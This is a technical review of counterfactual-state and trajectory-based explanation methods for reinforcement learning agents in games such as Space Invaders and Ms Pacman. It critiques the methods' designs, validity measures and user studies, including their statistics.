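Gradient descent that starts at 0 and takes small steps stops near 0.04, where the agent still has only a 2 per cent chance of choosing a'. The slope of the objective is 2z − 4π(a'), where 2z comes from the distance penalty and 4π(a') is the push towards a'. Because that push is proportional to the current probability of a', it starts at only 0.07, and the distance penalty cancels it almost immediately. The point we want, z = 1, is a local maximum of the objective.

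The other minimum is near 1.96, where the agent would choose a', but that is almost twice as far from the start as necessary. The two minima are equally deep, so even a search that found both would not favor the one that changes the action. Tripling the weight on the second term removes the first minimum but moves the other out to about 6.

Replacing log(1 − π(a')) with −log π(a') would help, because its gradient is largest when a' is improbable. The only minimum would then be exactly at z = 1, though this result depends on the numbers chosen. A program could also check whether the action has switched and discard the point if it hasn't. The relaxed objective doesn't by itself guarantee that the action switches or that the change is minimal. The same problem may be milder or worse in a 128-dimensional space with a trained agent.

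### What reaches the picture

Even when the search succeeds, G receives only the old E(s) and a list of action probabilities, not the point the search found. For Space Invaders, that list has six numbers. One internal state might favour moving right because a shot is falling on the left, and another because an enemy has appeared on the right. If both give the same probabilities, G generates the same picture for both. That picture depends on which screens tended to accompany those probabilities in the recordings.

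The picture can therefore show features that accompany an action without causing it. Suppose an agent shoots more often when few enemies remain and ignores damage to the barriers. Late in a game, few enemies usually remain and the barriers are badly damaged. Both features then help to predict shooting, so D pushes both out of E(s), and G learns to redraw both from the probabilities. When G generates a screen in which this agent would shoot, it may remove some enemies and also damage the barriers. A viewer would reasonably, but wrongly, conclude that barrier damage affects the agent's actions.

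None of the losses also passes the finished counterfactual picture back to the agent to see whether it chooses the intended action. Huber, Demmler and colleagues (2023), including Olson, later ran this check in *GANterfactual-RL* on the two Space Invaders agents from the 2021 study. The agents chose the intended action for only 18 and 17 per cent of the pictures. With six actions, pictures unrelated to the target would succeed about 17 per cent of the time.

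The check was slightly unfair because the agent takes four consecutive frames as input, and Huber and colleagues gave it four copies of one picture, with no motion between them. But their own method did much better under the same conditions, so the lack of motion is unlikely to be the main cause of the poor result.

In 2019, Olson and colleagues considered using the agent's probability for a' as a measure of quality but rejected it, because an obviously unrealistic image can score well, and so can an image with changes too small for a person to see. Both objections are correct, so a high score alone does not show that an image is a good explanation. A low score still counts against an image, because an image that would not change the agent's action is not a counterfactual state.

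### Good examples, two submarines and the ablated model

Many of the examples in the 2019 paper look like sensible answers. In Crazy Climber, where a man climbs a building, the agent would climb straight up if the enemy above him were gone. In Q*bert, where the character changes the colour of the squares it lands on, the agent would jump up and to the left if the square on the upper right had already changed colour. In one Seaquest example, the agent would turn the submarine around and fire if a new enemy appeared on the left. Olson and colleagues took the Seaquest example as evidence that the agent understands where enemies appear and which way the submarine faces. The example is consistent with that, but they did not put a real enemy on the left to see what the agent would do.

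Another Seaquest picture shows two submarines, although the game has only one. The paper presents it as an unrealistic result but doesn't trace the cause. E(s) may have kept the submarine's old position while the new probabilities fit a different one, so G drew both. Training with squared error favors such blends, as with the two half-transparent ships in the background section.

The training does not directly penalise impossible pictures. The discriminator, D, resembles a GAN's, and *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* lists the method among those that use GANs, but D receives only encodings. G learns from real screens paired with the probabilities the agent gave for them. When the explainer combines an old encoding with new probabilities, there is no real screen to compare the result with. This method also produced the altered Ms PacMan frame without a Ms PacMan, mentioned in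 the background section.

Small objects are also a problem, as the ball in Pong was for Rupprecht and colleagues' ordinary VAE. Olson and colleagues report that the shots in Space Invaders sometimes vanish. This can confuse viewers, because a missing shot could mean either that the agent might move differently without it or that G failed to draw it.

To test whether the encoder, the discriminator and the Wasserstein autoencoder were worth including, Olson and colleagues built a simpler version without them. Its generator rebuilds the screen from the agent's 256 numbers alone, and the search changes those numbers directly until a' becomes more probable. The resulting screens were clearly unrealistic. Because this ablation removes all three parts at once, it supports the combination but doesn't show how much each part contributes.

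They also tried the Contrastive Explanation Method, an existing technique for finding features whose absence matters to an image classifier's decision. Even after they searched at length for good settings, it either returned the original screen or covered it with specks of noise.

### Did the generated screens look real?

Olson and colleagues tested the pictures on 30 undergraduates and local residents who were not experts in machine learning. The participants played Space Invaders for five minutes, then rated the realism of 30 images on a scale from 1 to 6. The images were shown in random order, with ten from each source.

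| Source of the images | Average realism rating |
|---|---|
| Ablated model | 1.93 |
| Full method | 4.00 |
| Actual game | 4.97 |

The full method closes about two thirds of the gap between the ablated model and the real game. Even the real frames scored a full point below the maximum, so the participants were somewhat suspicious of all the frames.

The paper reports that the difference between generated and real screens was not statistically significant (p = 0.458, one-sided). The p-value is the probability of a result at least this extreme if there were no real difference. A large p-value can mean that the difference is tiny, or that the study was too small or its data too noisy to detect a big one. This study had only three participants, so it could easily have missed a large difference, and its result does not show that people couldn't tell the screens apart.

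To show that generated screens look about as real as game frames, a researcher would choose the largest negligible gap, perhaps half a point, before collecting the data. The entire confidence interval for the measured gap would then have to lie within that margin. The measured gap here was 0.97 points, so the result would have failed a half-point test however narrow the interval was.

The p-value is also surprisingly high for a gap of this size. If the participants' average gaps had a mean of 0.97 and a standard deviation of 1.5, that mean would be about 3.5 standard errors from zero, and the p-value would be far below 0.01. Perhaps the test compared something other than the 30 participants' averages, but Olson and colleagues don't specify this in the 2019 paper. The averages are easier to interpret than the test. Olson and colleagues conclude that the screens were close to realistic but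 had some flaws, which fairly describes an average of 4.00.

### Feeling that one understands the agent

The same 30 people then watched the agent play and received a tutorial on counterfactual states. Many found the idea confusing until a researcher explained it to them in person, which would be an obstacle for a tool aimed at non-experts. After the tutorial, the participants looked at ten counterfactual states, each beside the original screen and an image highlighting the changes.

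A program picked the screens using a measure based on entropy and skipped the two time steps after each pick. Although the method looks for minimal changes, the program then chose the alternative action that required the largest move in z_w, presumably because small changes are hard to see. It ignored the option of doing nothing. Selecting examples automatically kept the researchers from choosing flattering ones by hand.

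Participants rated their own understanding of the agent before and after seeing the states. Ratings rose for 15 people, fell for 8 and stayed the same for 7. The one-sided p-value was 0.098, which the paper describes as close to significant. There was no comparison group, so some of the 15 may have felt more confident because they had spent longer looking at the game.

Self-ratings are a poor measure of understanding. Towers, Du and colleagues (2025) tested this on 100 people with four other kinds of explanation in *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*. They trained Ms Pacman agents with four different goals, such as eating dots or losing a life as quickly as possible, and asked participants to identify each agent's goal from an explanation. Guessing would be right 25 per cent of the time. Participants were right most often with clips of recorded play,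 at 53 per cent, and least often with a heat map, at 22.5 per cent. Their ratings of how well they understood an explanation did not correlate with how often they were right, and many were highly overconfident.

Someone who discovers that an agent behaves oddly might sensibly report understanding it less, so the 8 people whose ratings fell in Olson and colleagues' study may have learned as much as the 15 whose ratings rose.

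Olson and colleagues acknowledged in their 2019 paper that an objective measure would be better. An obvious one was how well people could predict the agent's next action, but they cited earlier work in which this proved difficult because agents' choices can be counterintuitive. For the 2021 paper, they instead asked people to find a faulty agent.

### Finding the agent that cannot see its ship

Olson and colleagues trained two Space Invaders agents, one normal and one that could not see the ship it controlled. Sixty people, in two groups of 30, had to identify the flawed agent, first without explanations and then after seeing explanations of both agents.

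One group saw generated counterfactual states, and the other saw the results of a nearest-neighbour baseline, which searches a record of the agent's play for the frame most similar to the current one in which the agent took a different action. Such a frame is realistic, but it may differ from the current one in many ways, most of which may have nothing to do with the action.

| Explanation | Correct before | Correct after |
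|---|---|---|
| Generated states | 17 of 30 | 27 of 30 |
| Nearest real frames | 19 of 30 | 14 of 30 |

The groups started at about the same level but differed widely by the end. Fisher's exact test, which suits small tables, gives a p-value of about 0.0006 for the difference between 27 and 14.

The participants also described what they thought was wrong with the agent. Before seeing any generated states, nobody in that group named the specific flaw, and afterwards 60 per cent did. This is stronger evidence than the choice between agents, because a participant can pick the right agent by luck but is unlikely to guess that the agent can't see its own ship.

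The paper's table shows that fewer people answered correctly after seeing the nearest real frames (14, down from 19), although the paper states that these frames also helped participants. This mistake probably comes from the statistical test. The paper reports p-values of 0.0011 and 0.0009 for the changes within the two groups, which closely match those from a chi-squared test that uses the answers given before the explanations as the expected counts. Such a test detects any change in the answers, including a change for the worse. In the nearest-frame group, the drop in correct answers contributes only (14 − 19)²/19 = 1.3 to a total of about 14. Nearly all of the rest comes from changes in how many people gave each of the other possible answers.

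Since the same people answered twice, a better test would count how many switched to the right answer and how many switched away from it. The totals are enough to bound the result of such a test. In the group that saw generated states, only three people were not correct at the end, so at most three can have switched away from the right answer. McNemar's exact test therefore gives a two-sided p-value between 0.002 and about 0.02, which supports a real improvement. In the other group, the p-value cannot be lower than about 0.06, even if five people switched away from the right answer and nobody switched to it. There is therefore no sign that nearest frames helped, and not quite enough evidence to show that they did harm.

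There is good reason to suspect harm, though, because the flawed agent's choices do not depend on where the ship is. A frame in which the agent acts differently could therefore show the ship almost anywhere. A search that compares pixels would give such a small object little weight, and one that compares the agent's internal numbers would give it none. Participants would see the ship in a new place whenever the action changed, and could easily conclude that the agent was using the ship's position to choose its actions.

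The encoder lets generated states avoid this problem. The ship's position is of little use in predicting the flawed agent's action, so E(s) can retain it and G can draw the ship where it was. For the normal agent, the position helps predict the action, so D causes the encoder to drop it and G has to redraw the ship. Across several examples, the ship moves for the normal agent but not for the flawed one.

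It is hard to know how far this success would extend, because the study used one game and one flaw. The flaw also suits the method unusually well, since the agent was blind to a single visible object. An agent that sees the ship but misjudges how fast shots fall would be a harder case, because a still picture does not show speed.

Olson and colleagues also used a different λ for the flawed agent. Because λ affects how much of the picture changes when the probabilities change, it could account for part of the visible difference between the two agents. The researchers had built the flaw themselves and knew which agent had it. Someone testing an unfamiliar agent would have to choose λ without that knowledge, and too low a value could make the ship look frozen even for a normal agent. A fairer test would use the same rule to set λ for both agents, or have someone set it without knowing which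 agent was flawed.

The comparison between the two groups has a similar weakness, because the researchers used different rules to choose the alternative action for generated states and for nearest frames. If one group's rule tended to pick actions that produced clearer contrasts, that group had an advantage unrelated to whether its images were generated or real. Participants also saw highlights and summary charts beside the images, and could have noticed from those that the ship never changed, without learning much from the generated screens. A group that saw only the images would have separated their effect from that of the highlights and charts.

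Huber and colleagues later found that pictures made by this method for the same two agents rarely led the agents to take the intended action. This is compatible with the study's result, because the task did not require the pictures to work as counterfactuals. As Huber and colleagues point out, it was enough that the ship stayed the same while other objects frequently changed. Participants could learn from this which object the agent ignored, even if the altered screens would not have changed its action. To test whether people learn from the pictures what would change the agent's action, an experimenter could show them a real screen with one of the suggested changes, such as an enemy removed, and ask what the agent will do.

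## 2022: from single images to trajectories and outcomes

Even a perfect counterfactual state explains only one decision. Olson and colleagues acknowledged in 2021 that their method did not address the long-term effects of following a policy. Gajcin and Dusparic (2024), in *ACTER*, illustrate the problem with a car that crashes into another vehicle. Two altered images show the car safe, one in the left lane and one in the right. But a third vehicle had been blocking the left lane, so the car could not have moved there. A viewer who sees only the altered images cannot tell which lane the car could have reached.

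Two groups had already tried to look further ahead. In *Outcome-Guided Counterfactuals for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Yeh, Sequeira and colleagues (2022) still generated single states, but changed them until a forecast, such as the agent's expected reward, also changed. In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Policies through Counterfactual Trajectories*, Frost, Watkins and colleagues (2021) moved the agent to unfamiliar places in a simulator and recorded what it did next, without using a generative model.

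### Changing what the agent expects

Yeh and colleagues recorded 1,000 episodes of a trained agent in each of three tasks. For every state they also computed three outcome variables from the agent's internal numbers:

- Value is the total future reward that the agent expects.
- Confidence is high when the policy puts most of its probability on one action.
- Riskiness is the gap between the best and worst results that the agent expects from its possible actions, much like the importance score in HIGHLIGHTS.

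Someone assessing a self-driving car could ask what would make it riskier. If the answer is a scene with added jaywalkers, the car's agent seems to recognise the danger to pedestrians.

The generator is a VAE with extra networks that predict each outcome from the latent code z. The VAE and the predictors are trained together, so the code has to preserve whatever helps predict the outcomes. This should help preserve small but important objects like the four-pixel shot, because the agent's expected reward is harder to predict without them.

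The user picks a state, an outcome and a direction. Value has to change by two standard deviations, and the other outcomes by 0.5 on a scale from −1 to 1. Yeh and colleagues' interpolation method works in three steps:

1. Find the most similar recorded state in which the outcome differs by enough.
2. Encode the original state as z₀ and the recorded one as z₁, then move along the line z = z₀ + α(z₁ − z₀), starting from α = 0.
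3. Stop at the first point where the predictor gives a large enough change, and decode it.

Suppose the original state has a riskiness of −0.2, the recorded state has 0.6, and the target is 0.3. If the predicted riskiness rises at a constant rate along the line, the search stops at α = 0.625, and the decoded state keeps more of the original scene than the recorded state does. If only α = 1 meets the target, the search fails because it ends at the recorded state.

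The gradient method doesn't need a recorded state to aim for. It repeats the step

z ← z + sλ∇y(z)

where y(z) is the predicted outcome, s is 1 to raise it or −1 to lower it, and λ sets the size of the step. It stops when the predicted change is large enough, or gives up after 1,000 steps.

Both methods also adjust the code z to make the state more plausible. They decode z into a state, then encode and decode that state again. If a building that should be unique appears twice, the VAE will probably reconstruct the scene with one copy, because its training scenes had only one. The anomaly score is the difference between the two decoded states, and the adjustment moves z in a direction that should reduce such differences.

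### Whose outcome changed?

The tasks were Cartpole, in which a cart balances a pole; Canniballs, a grid game in which the player eats weaker creatures and avoids stronger ones; and a StarCraft II battle that Yeh and colleagues designed. Each method received 600 queries per task. The distance in the table is roughly the number of features that differ from the original state, with numerical features counted in proportion to how much they changed.

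| Task | Method | Distance | Anomaly score | Enough change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cartpole | Nearest recorded state | 1.28 | 0.11 | 100% |
| Cartpole | Interpolation | 0.86 | 0.07 | 50% |
| Cartpole | Gradient | 0.99 | 0.31 | 98% |
| Canniballs | Nearest recorded state | 1,755 | 0.00 | 67% |
| Canniballs | Interpolation | 5 | 0.20 | 67% |
| Canniballs | Gradient | 19 | 12.56 | 99% |
| StarCraft II | Nearest recorded state | 1,746 | 7.52 | 100% |
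| StarCraft II | Interpolation | 1,235 | 30.38 | 67% |
| StarCraft II | Gradient | 83 | 33.73 | 97% |

In the two larger games, the nearest recorded state differed from the original in so many ways that a viewer could hardly tell which differences mattered. The gradient method made far smaller changes and almost always met its target, but produced less plausible states.

The last column is weaker evidence than it looks, because whether a generated state has met the target is judged by the predictor's output. Yeh and colleagues did not give the generated states to the agent to check whether its value, confidence or riskiness changed. On held-out recordings, the predictors' mean squared error was below 0.1. An error just under that limit would mean a typical miss of about 0.3, which is large compared with a required change of 0.5. The misses could be larger on generated states, since the gradient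 method searches for codes that produce extreme predictions. In Canniballs, interpolation met the target after changing only about five features. The agent's assessment may depend on those five, or the predictor's output may change with small shifts in the code that would not affect the agent's assessment.

The examples therefore depend on the policy only through the recordings. The policy produced the recorded runs, and the agent's own networks supplied the outcomes, so retraining the agent would change the data. But the search never runs the agent, whereas Rupprecht and colleagues' search ran every candidate screen through it. Yeh and colleagues' examples show which features accompanied a high or low outcome in the recordings. As with the damaged barriers in Space Invaders, some of those features may have had no effect on the agent.

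Yeh and colleagues wanted a method for cases where the agent and its environment are unavailable for experiments. This is a good reason to use a predictor, although someone must already have recorded the agent's internal numbers. In their own tests they had the agents, so they could have checked the predictions directly.

There is better evidence that joint training makes the states more plausible. Yeh and colleagues labelled 4,176 reconstructed StarCraft scenes as normal or anomalous, looking for half-drawn units and duplicated buildings. They then chose a cut-off for the anomaly score that classified 95 per cent of the test scenes correctly, compared with 66 per cent if every scene were called normal. By this cut-off, the gradient method produced 46 anomalous scenes with joint training and 107 when the VAE had learned only to reconstruct. The plausibility adjustment made little difference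 to the gradient method (46 scenes instead of 48), but it cut the number for interpolation from 20 to 4. Some of that reduction may be artificial, because the adjustment targets nearly the same quantity that the score measures.

Yeh and colleagues did not test the examples on people, and wrote that an evaluation of their usefulness was still in development.

### Filming the agent somewhere new

Frost and colleagues wanted to help people predict how an agent would behave after a change in its circumstances. An agent that always starts in the same room may take nearly the same route every time, so recordings of it say little about the other rooms. Their method has four steps:

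1. Run the agent as usual and pause at a random moment.
2. Let a separate exploration policy take over and move to a less familiar state.
3. Give control back to the agent and let it finish the run.
4. Show people videos of what the agent did from there.

This changes only the distribution of starting states, p(s₀), in the trajectory formula from the background section. The agent still chooses the actions and the simulator still supplies the dynamics, so the videos are realistic and faithful. Frost and colleagues could have placed the agent directly in a random state, but it might then have started somewhere it could never reach. An exploration policy rules this out because it uses only legal moves.

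The videos are less useful if the dynamics change everywhere, because the same actions then lead to different results. They can still help if the dynamics change in only a few places, since the agent will behave as usual once it leaves them.

The test environment was a grid of four connected rooms, simple enough for Frost and colleagues to hand-write an exploration policy that covered all reachable squares evenly. Their study therefore tested whether varied starting points help people, but not whether a learned exploration policy could find such points in a harder environment.

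Participants from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs, each watched ten runs and answered ten questions. One group saw random runs from the usual starting room. A second saw runs that included "critical" states, where the policy was most certain of its action, and began in the same room. A third saw runs from the new starting points, which Frost and colleagues call counterfactual states.

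In one task, participants saw the agent in a room where it usually failed and had to pick its real behaviour from three videos. In the other, they predicted whether the agent would reach its goal from a given position.

| Runs shown | Picked the agent's behaviour | Predicted success or failure |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 4% | 63% |
| Critical | 15% | 64% |
| Counterfactual | 36% | 69% |

The counterfactual group picked the right behaviour significantly more often than the other two groups, but guessing would have been right 33 per cent of the time. More strikingly, the other two groups scored far below chance. They had only seen the agent in a room where it usually succeeded, and one of the wrong videos showed a policy that always succeeded, so many of them probably chose that one. The new starting points seem to have kept people from being misled, but not to have taught them much about how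 the agent failed. Each group had only ten people.

The groups' success predictions did not differ by a statistically significant amount. With 17 to 21 people per group, the study could easily have missed a modest benefit, but every group also scored poorly. Frost and colleagues used two agents, each of which could succeed from only one of the four rooms. If the questions covered the rooms evenly, always answering "failure" would have been right 75 per cent of the time, more often than any of the groups.

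Frost and colleagues noticed that many participants arrived with assumptions, for example that an agent that does well in one situation will do well everywhere. They also suspected that participants had too little experience or time to study the agent carefully. The task was also difficult because the ten videos were spread over four rooms, which left only two or three per room. Viewers had to notice that the starting room mattered, then remember which room went with success. The study didn't test which of these explanations was right.

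### Selected recordings as the standard to beat

Selection failed in that study because all the recordings came from one room. It has done better when the recordings cover the situations people are asked about.

In *HIGHLIGHTS*, Amir and Amir (2018) ran their algorithm on 50 games by each of three Pac-Man agents, trained for 200, 400 and 2,000 games. Its summary of each agent contained the five moments with the highest importance scores, each shown in a clip of 40 game states. Participants watched summaries of two agents and chose one to play on their behalf, earning a 10-cent bonus if they picked the better player. The videos did not show the score.

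In the first experiment, 40 people compared HIGHLIGHTS with randomly chosen clips and with the first clips from the agent's play. They chose the better agent significantly more often with HIGHLIGHTS. The first clips were especially misleading when people compared the best agent with the worst, apparently because the best agent took more risks early on.

A second experiment, with 48 people, added a version called HIGHLIGHTS-DIV. It compares each new moment with the most similar one already in the summary and keeps the more important of the two, so the summary doesn't fill up with near-copies. Compared with random clips, the odds of a correct choice were 3.06 times as high with HIGHLIGHTS and 5.15 times as high with HIGHLIGHTS-DIV. For example, if people had been right 60 per cent of the time with random clips, they would have been right about 82 per cent of the time with HIGHLIGHTS and about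 89 per cent with HIGHLIGHTS-DIV. Participants chose better with HIGHLIGHTS than with random clips but were no more confident.

In *Interestingness Elements for Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, Sequeira and Gervasio (2020) asked which kinds of moments a summary should contain. They trained three agents to play Frogger, in which a frog crosses a road and then a river. One played well, one saw cars from so far away that it became overcautious, and one had received such a large penalty for drowning that it never crossed the river. The researchers selected clips in 11 ways, for example by choosing common situations, rare ones, or moments when the agent was uncertain. They analysed answers from 77 people, who each saw six of the 11 selections.

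No selection of clips worked for every agent and question. Sequeira and Gervasio scored each selection from 0 to 1 by how far people's relative ratings of the three agents differed from the agents' real performance, with 0 meaning a perfect match. Clips of common situations scored 0.00 when people rated which players could reach advanced levels, but 0.73 when they rated which players needed help. Clips of rare situations scored 0.92 and 0.03. Mixing common and rare situations scored 0.06 on both questions, but adding still more variety did not help. Including one clip of every kind worked badly and left people less confident than any other selection.

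One of Sequeira and Gervasio's measures had a flaw. To judge whether people knew where each agent needed practice, they compared the answers with where the agent had died. The agent that avoided water never entered the river, so it never died there. Anyone who correctly said it needed practice there would have made the answers look less accurate.

HIGHLIGHTS is still a standard comparison. *SySLLM* (Admoni, Ben-Porat and Amir, 2025) compared HIGHLIGHTS-DIV videos with summaries written by a language model. Of the 192 people in the analysis, 75.5 per cent thought the text was better for understanding the agent. But when they had to match a summary to the right agent, the two formats did not differ significantly.

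### Different questions, different tests

Gajcin and Dusparic tested another kind of example, which they generated with a simulator. After a car crash, their program goes back five steps and searches for a similar sequence of actions that would have avoided it. It found at least one for 89 per cent of 247 crashes. These actions come from the search rather than the agent, so the examples show what was possible in that environment but not how the agent tends to act.

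Sixty people took part in their study. Half saw the alternative actions, and the others were told only which action to change. Everyone then looked at nine new crashes without explanations. The results were almost the same in both groups, but people who had seen the alternatives were significantly more confident in their understanding.

The table puts these studies beside the Space Invaders test from the previous section.

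| Study | What people saw | What they had to do | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amir and Amir | Selected clips | Choose the better player | Better than with random clips |
| Sequeira and Gervasio | Selected clips | Judge strengths and weaknesses | Depended on the clips, agent and question |
| Frost and colleagues | Runs from new starting points | Recognise the agent's behaviour | 36%, against 4% and 15% |
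| Frost and colleagues | Runs from new starting points | Predict success | 69%, against 63% and 64% |
| Gajcin and Dusparic | Alternative actions | Identify the action to change | 43%, against 42% |
| Gajcin and Dusparic | Alternative actions | Say how to prevent the crash | 17%, against 19% |
| Olson and colleagues | Generated states | Find the flawed agent | 27 of 30, against 14 of 30 |

We can't rank the methods from these results, because the tasks required different kinds of knowledge. Seeing one of two Pac-Man players get caught by a ghost can be enough to choose the better one. Predicting success requires some idea of how often and where the agent fails. To discover that an agent can't see its own ship, a viewer has to notice that the ship never affects the agent's actions, which is easier when little else on the screen changes. Too much changes at once in a HIGHLIGHTS clip for a viewer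 to notice this. Counterfactual states are of little use for comparing two players because they don't show how the game turns out.

None of these studies gave one group generated examples and another group HIGHLIGHTS clips of the same agents. The nearest real frames that Olson and colleagues used are a weaker comparison because they were unrelated single frames rather than clips of play. It is therefore unknown whether generated states would work better than well-chosen recordings, even for finding flaws.

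### When a simulator is enough

A generator adds little to an engineer's understanding of what an agent will do in a situation if the engineer can set up that situation in a simulator. The engineer can run the agent there and watch, repeating the run if chance is involved. Engineers can also use a simulator to answer many questions about alternatives. In *TalkToAgent* (2025), a language model turns a question, such as what would happen at a different pump voltage, into code for an alternative policy, which the system then runs.

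All three of Yeh and colleagues' tasks had simulators. A Cartpole state is four numbers, so someone could investigate what lowers the agent's expected reward by tilting the pole a little further and reading the new estimate. Counterfactual states may not need a generator either. If a game's program stores its enemies as a list, an engineer can delete one and see whether the ship now moves right.

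The case for a generator is stronger when the only data are recordings, such as camera footage from a robot in a building that nobody has simulated. It is also stronger when a working simulator is hard to edit and the user needs a state very close to the original. Recordings may not contain such a state. When Olson and colleagues searched 25 million frames of Space Invaders, some of the nearest matches still had many enemies added or removed. A gradient search can also look for a rare combination of circumstances that an exploration policy would take a very long time to reach.

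Even then, an engineer with access to the agent's network can check its response to a generated state. Finding out what would happen next is harder because it requires a simulator that can start from that state or a world model that predicts the states that follow.

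## 2023 to 2026: turning a game image into one where the agent acts differently

Olson and colleagues did not train their generator to make images that changed the agent's action, and in later tests its images rarely did. In 2023, Huber and colleagues introduced GANterfactual-RL, which uses the agent's actions in training. The method is based on programs that turn a photograph of a horse into one of a zebra. Such a program learns from two collections of photographs what distinguishes the two animals, then changes those features and leaves the background alone. Huber and colleagues sorted game frames into collections by the action the agent chose in each. Turning a "left" frame into a "right" frame should then change whatever made the agent go left.

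In their opening example, Ms Pacman goes left and misses the fastest route to a pill in the top right corner. The agent may have been avoiding a ghost, or it may not have recognised the shorter route. The altered frame, in which the agent would go right, has no ghost, which suggests that the agent went left to avoid it.

### Translating a frame from one action to another

The Ms Pacman agents could move up, down, left or right, or do nothing, which gives 20 possible translations from one action to another. Huber and colleagues used StarGAN, an existing design in which a single generator learns all of them. The generator G takes a frame s and a target action a' and outputs an altered frame G(s,a'). The discriminator has two outputs: D_src scores how real a frame looks, and D_cls estimates the probability of each action. Training combines three losses, the first of which is for realism:

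L_adv = average D_src(real frames) − average D_src(generated frames) − gradient penalty

As in an ordinary GAN, the discriminator is trained to raise this quantity and G is trained to lower it. The penalty keeps the score from changing too steeply between real and generated frames, which helps stabilise training.

The second loss has two parts, which connect frames to actions:

L_real = average of −log D_cls(a|s)

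L_fake = average of −log D_cls(a'|G(s,a'))

The discriminator lowers L_real by learning to predict the agent's action from a recorded frame. The generator G lowers L_fake by generating frames for which D_cls predicts the target action. If D_cls gives that action a probability of 0.1, L_fake is 2.30, and if it gives 0.9, L_fake is 0.11.

The third loss involves a round trip:

L_rec = average of ‖s − G(G(s,a'),a)‖₁

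G translates the frame to the target action and back again, and L_rec adds up the pixel differences between the result and the original. Huber and colleagues gave L_rec ten times the weight of L_fake to discourage unnecessary changes. But L_rec only penalises changes that G cannot undo. Deleting a ghost increases L_rec because the altered frame no longer shows where to put the ghost back. G can reduce L_rec by leaving a faint mark where the ghost was, which may explain some of the visual flaws that people later complained about.

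These formulas replace the agent with D_cls, which learns only from recorded frames and actions. The method therefore needs no access to the agent's internal layers, and Huber and colleagues could use it on agents from three different training algorithms. The drawback is that G learns from D_cls's predictions, which may differ from the agent's choices, especially on generated frames unlike any in the recordings.

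### Preparing the recordings

Huber and colleagues collected 400,000 frames from each agent. They had the agent act randomly a fifth of the time to reach more varied situations, but left out the frames with random actions because the agent had not chosen those actions. For Ms Pacman, they then removed duplicates, which are common because trained agents tend to repeat a few routes. They also discarded frames from the more frequent actions until all five actions were equally common. This left between 40,580 and 277,045 frames per agent.

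With this preparation, 59 per cent of the frames generated for one Ms Pacman agent led to the target action, compared with 45 per cent without it. The researchers also left out the random mirroring of images that is a standard part of StarGAN's training. Mirroring is harmless for photographs of faces, but it would turn a frame where the agent goes left into one where it should go right.

### How often the agent switches

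The comparison with Olson and colleagues' method used the two Space Invaders agents from the 2021 study and three new Ms Pacman agents. The blue-ghost agent trained on the game's normal points, which are highest for eating ghosts that have turned blue. The power-pill agent earned reward only for eating the pills that turn ghosts blue. The survival agent earned a reward of 1 for every step on which no ghost killed it.

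Validity is the share of generated frames for which the agent chooses the target action. Huber and colleagues define sparsity as the share of pixel values that stay exactly the same.

| Agent | Validity, Huber | Validity, Olson | Sparsity, Huber | Sparsity, Olson |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blue-ghost | 59% | 28% | 73% | 33% |
| Power-pill | 49% | 20% | 70% | 32% |
| Survival | 46% | 20% | 45% | 32% |
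| Space Invaders, normal | 70% | 18% | 97% | 89% |
| Space Invaders, flawed | 53% | 17% | 96% | 94% |

GANterfactual-RL was better for every agent, but 30 to 54 per cent of its frames were still unfaithful, meaning the agent would not have acted as the caption said. It was also faster, because it needs only one pass through the generator, which took about 0.01 seconds. The older method searches by gradient descent, which took 0.02 to 6 seconds on average, depending on the agent.

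A third measure, proximity, is based on the average size of the change in each pixel:

proximity = 1 − ‖s − s'‖₁ / (255 · number of pixel values)

An unchanged frame has a proximity of 1. GANterfactual-RL scored between 0.995 and 0.998, and the older method between 0.992 and 0.995. Most of a game screen is background, so proximity is almost always close to 1. If a character covers 100 pixels of a 20,000-pixel frame and deleting it changes those pixels by half the colour range, proximity falls by only 0.0025, so a frame can lose its main character and still score very well.

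### The missing Ms Pacman

In the background section's example from *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, the older method erased Ms Pacman when it tried to turn a frame where the agent chooses "right" into one where it chooses "left". Given the same frame, GANterfactual-RL showed her, partly drawn, on the left of the maze.

Ms Pacman probably vanished for the same reason the ships in the background section were half-transparent. Her position helps to predict the action, so the older method's encoder drops it, and the generator averages all the positions that fit the new action probabilities. If 50 positions were equally likely and did not overlap, she would appear at each with a fiftieth of her brightness, too faint to see. GANterfactual-RL instead gives its generator the whole original frame, and its discriminator can learn that real frames contain Ms Pacman.

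The newer frame looks more like the game, but it doesn't answer the viewer's question well. Someone who asks why Ms Pacman went right wants to know what would have made the agent act differently from the same position. The newer frame moves her, so it shows that the agent goes left in a different place, which the viewer could have learned from an ordinary recording.

### Causes and things that go with them

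Ms Pacman eats pellets as she moves, so going left along a corridor leaves an empty trail on her right. She also faces the way she is moving. Both features help D_cls classify a frame as "left", but they result from moving left and need not be reasons for it. G could get a frame classified as "left" by turning her round and erasing some pellets.

Running the frame through the agent would catch this if the agent ignored both features, because it would keep going right. But suppose G also adds a ghost on the right, and the agent flees left. The frame is now valid, yet a viewer may conclude that the agent went left because the pellets on the right were gone. Validity shows that the changes together were enough to switch the action, but some of them may not have mattered.

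An engineer could find which change made the agent switch actions by undoing one change at a time. If the agent still goes left when the pellets return but goes right when the ghost disappears, the ghost caused the switch in that frame. Huber and colleagues measured validity only for complete frames.

The paper's examples give some evidence that GANterfactual-RL picks up what an agent responds to. The method sometimes moved the ship for the normal Space Invaders agent, but did not move it for the agent that could not see it. Huber and colleagues conclude that their frames would be about as useful as the older ones for finding the flawed agent. That seems likely, but they did not repeat the earlier test on people.

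### What people learned about three Pac-Man agents

In the GANterfactual-RL study, people had a harder task: working out what each of three Ms Pacman agents was trying to do. The 90 participants, recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, first played the game and passed a quiz on its rules. Everyone saw five frames per agent, selected by HIGHLIGHTS-DIV, with the agent's action in each. One group saw only these. The other two groups also had a slider that faded each frame into a counterfactual frame, made by Olson and colleagues' method for one group and by GANterfactual-RL for the other. After exclusions, the groups had 30, 28 and 23 people.

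In the understanding task, participants chose up to two objects that they thought mattered most to each of the three agents, such as power pills or blue ghosts. They earned a point per agent for choosing the right object and no wrong one, and choosing Ms Pacman herself didn't affect the score. The maximum was 3 points, and choosing one of the other five objects at random each time would average 0.6.

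The average was 0.80 without counterfactual frames, 1.18 with the older method and 1.65 with GANterfactual-RL. Its advantage was statistically significant over both no counterfactual frames (p = 0.001) and the older method (p = 0.038). Both tests were one-sided. A two-sided test against the older method would give a p-value of about 0.08, so that advantage is less certain.

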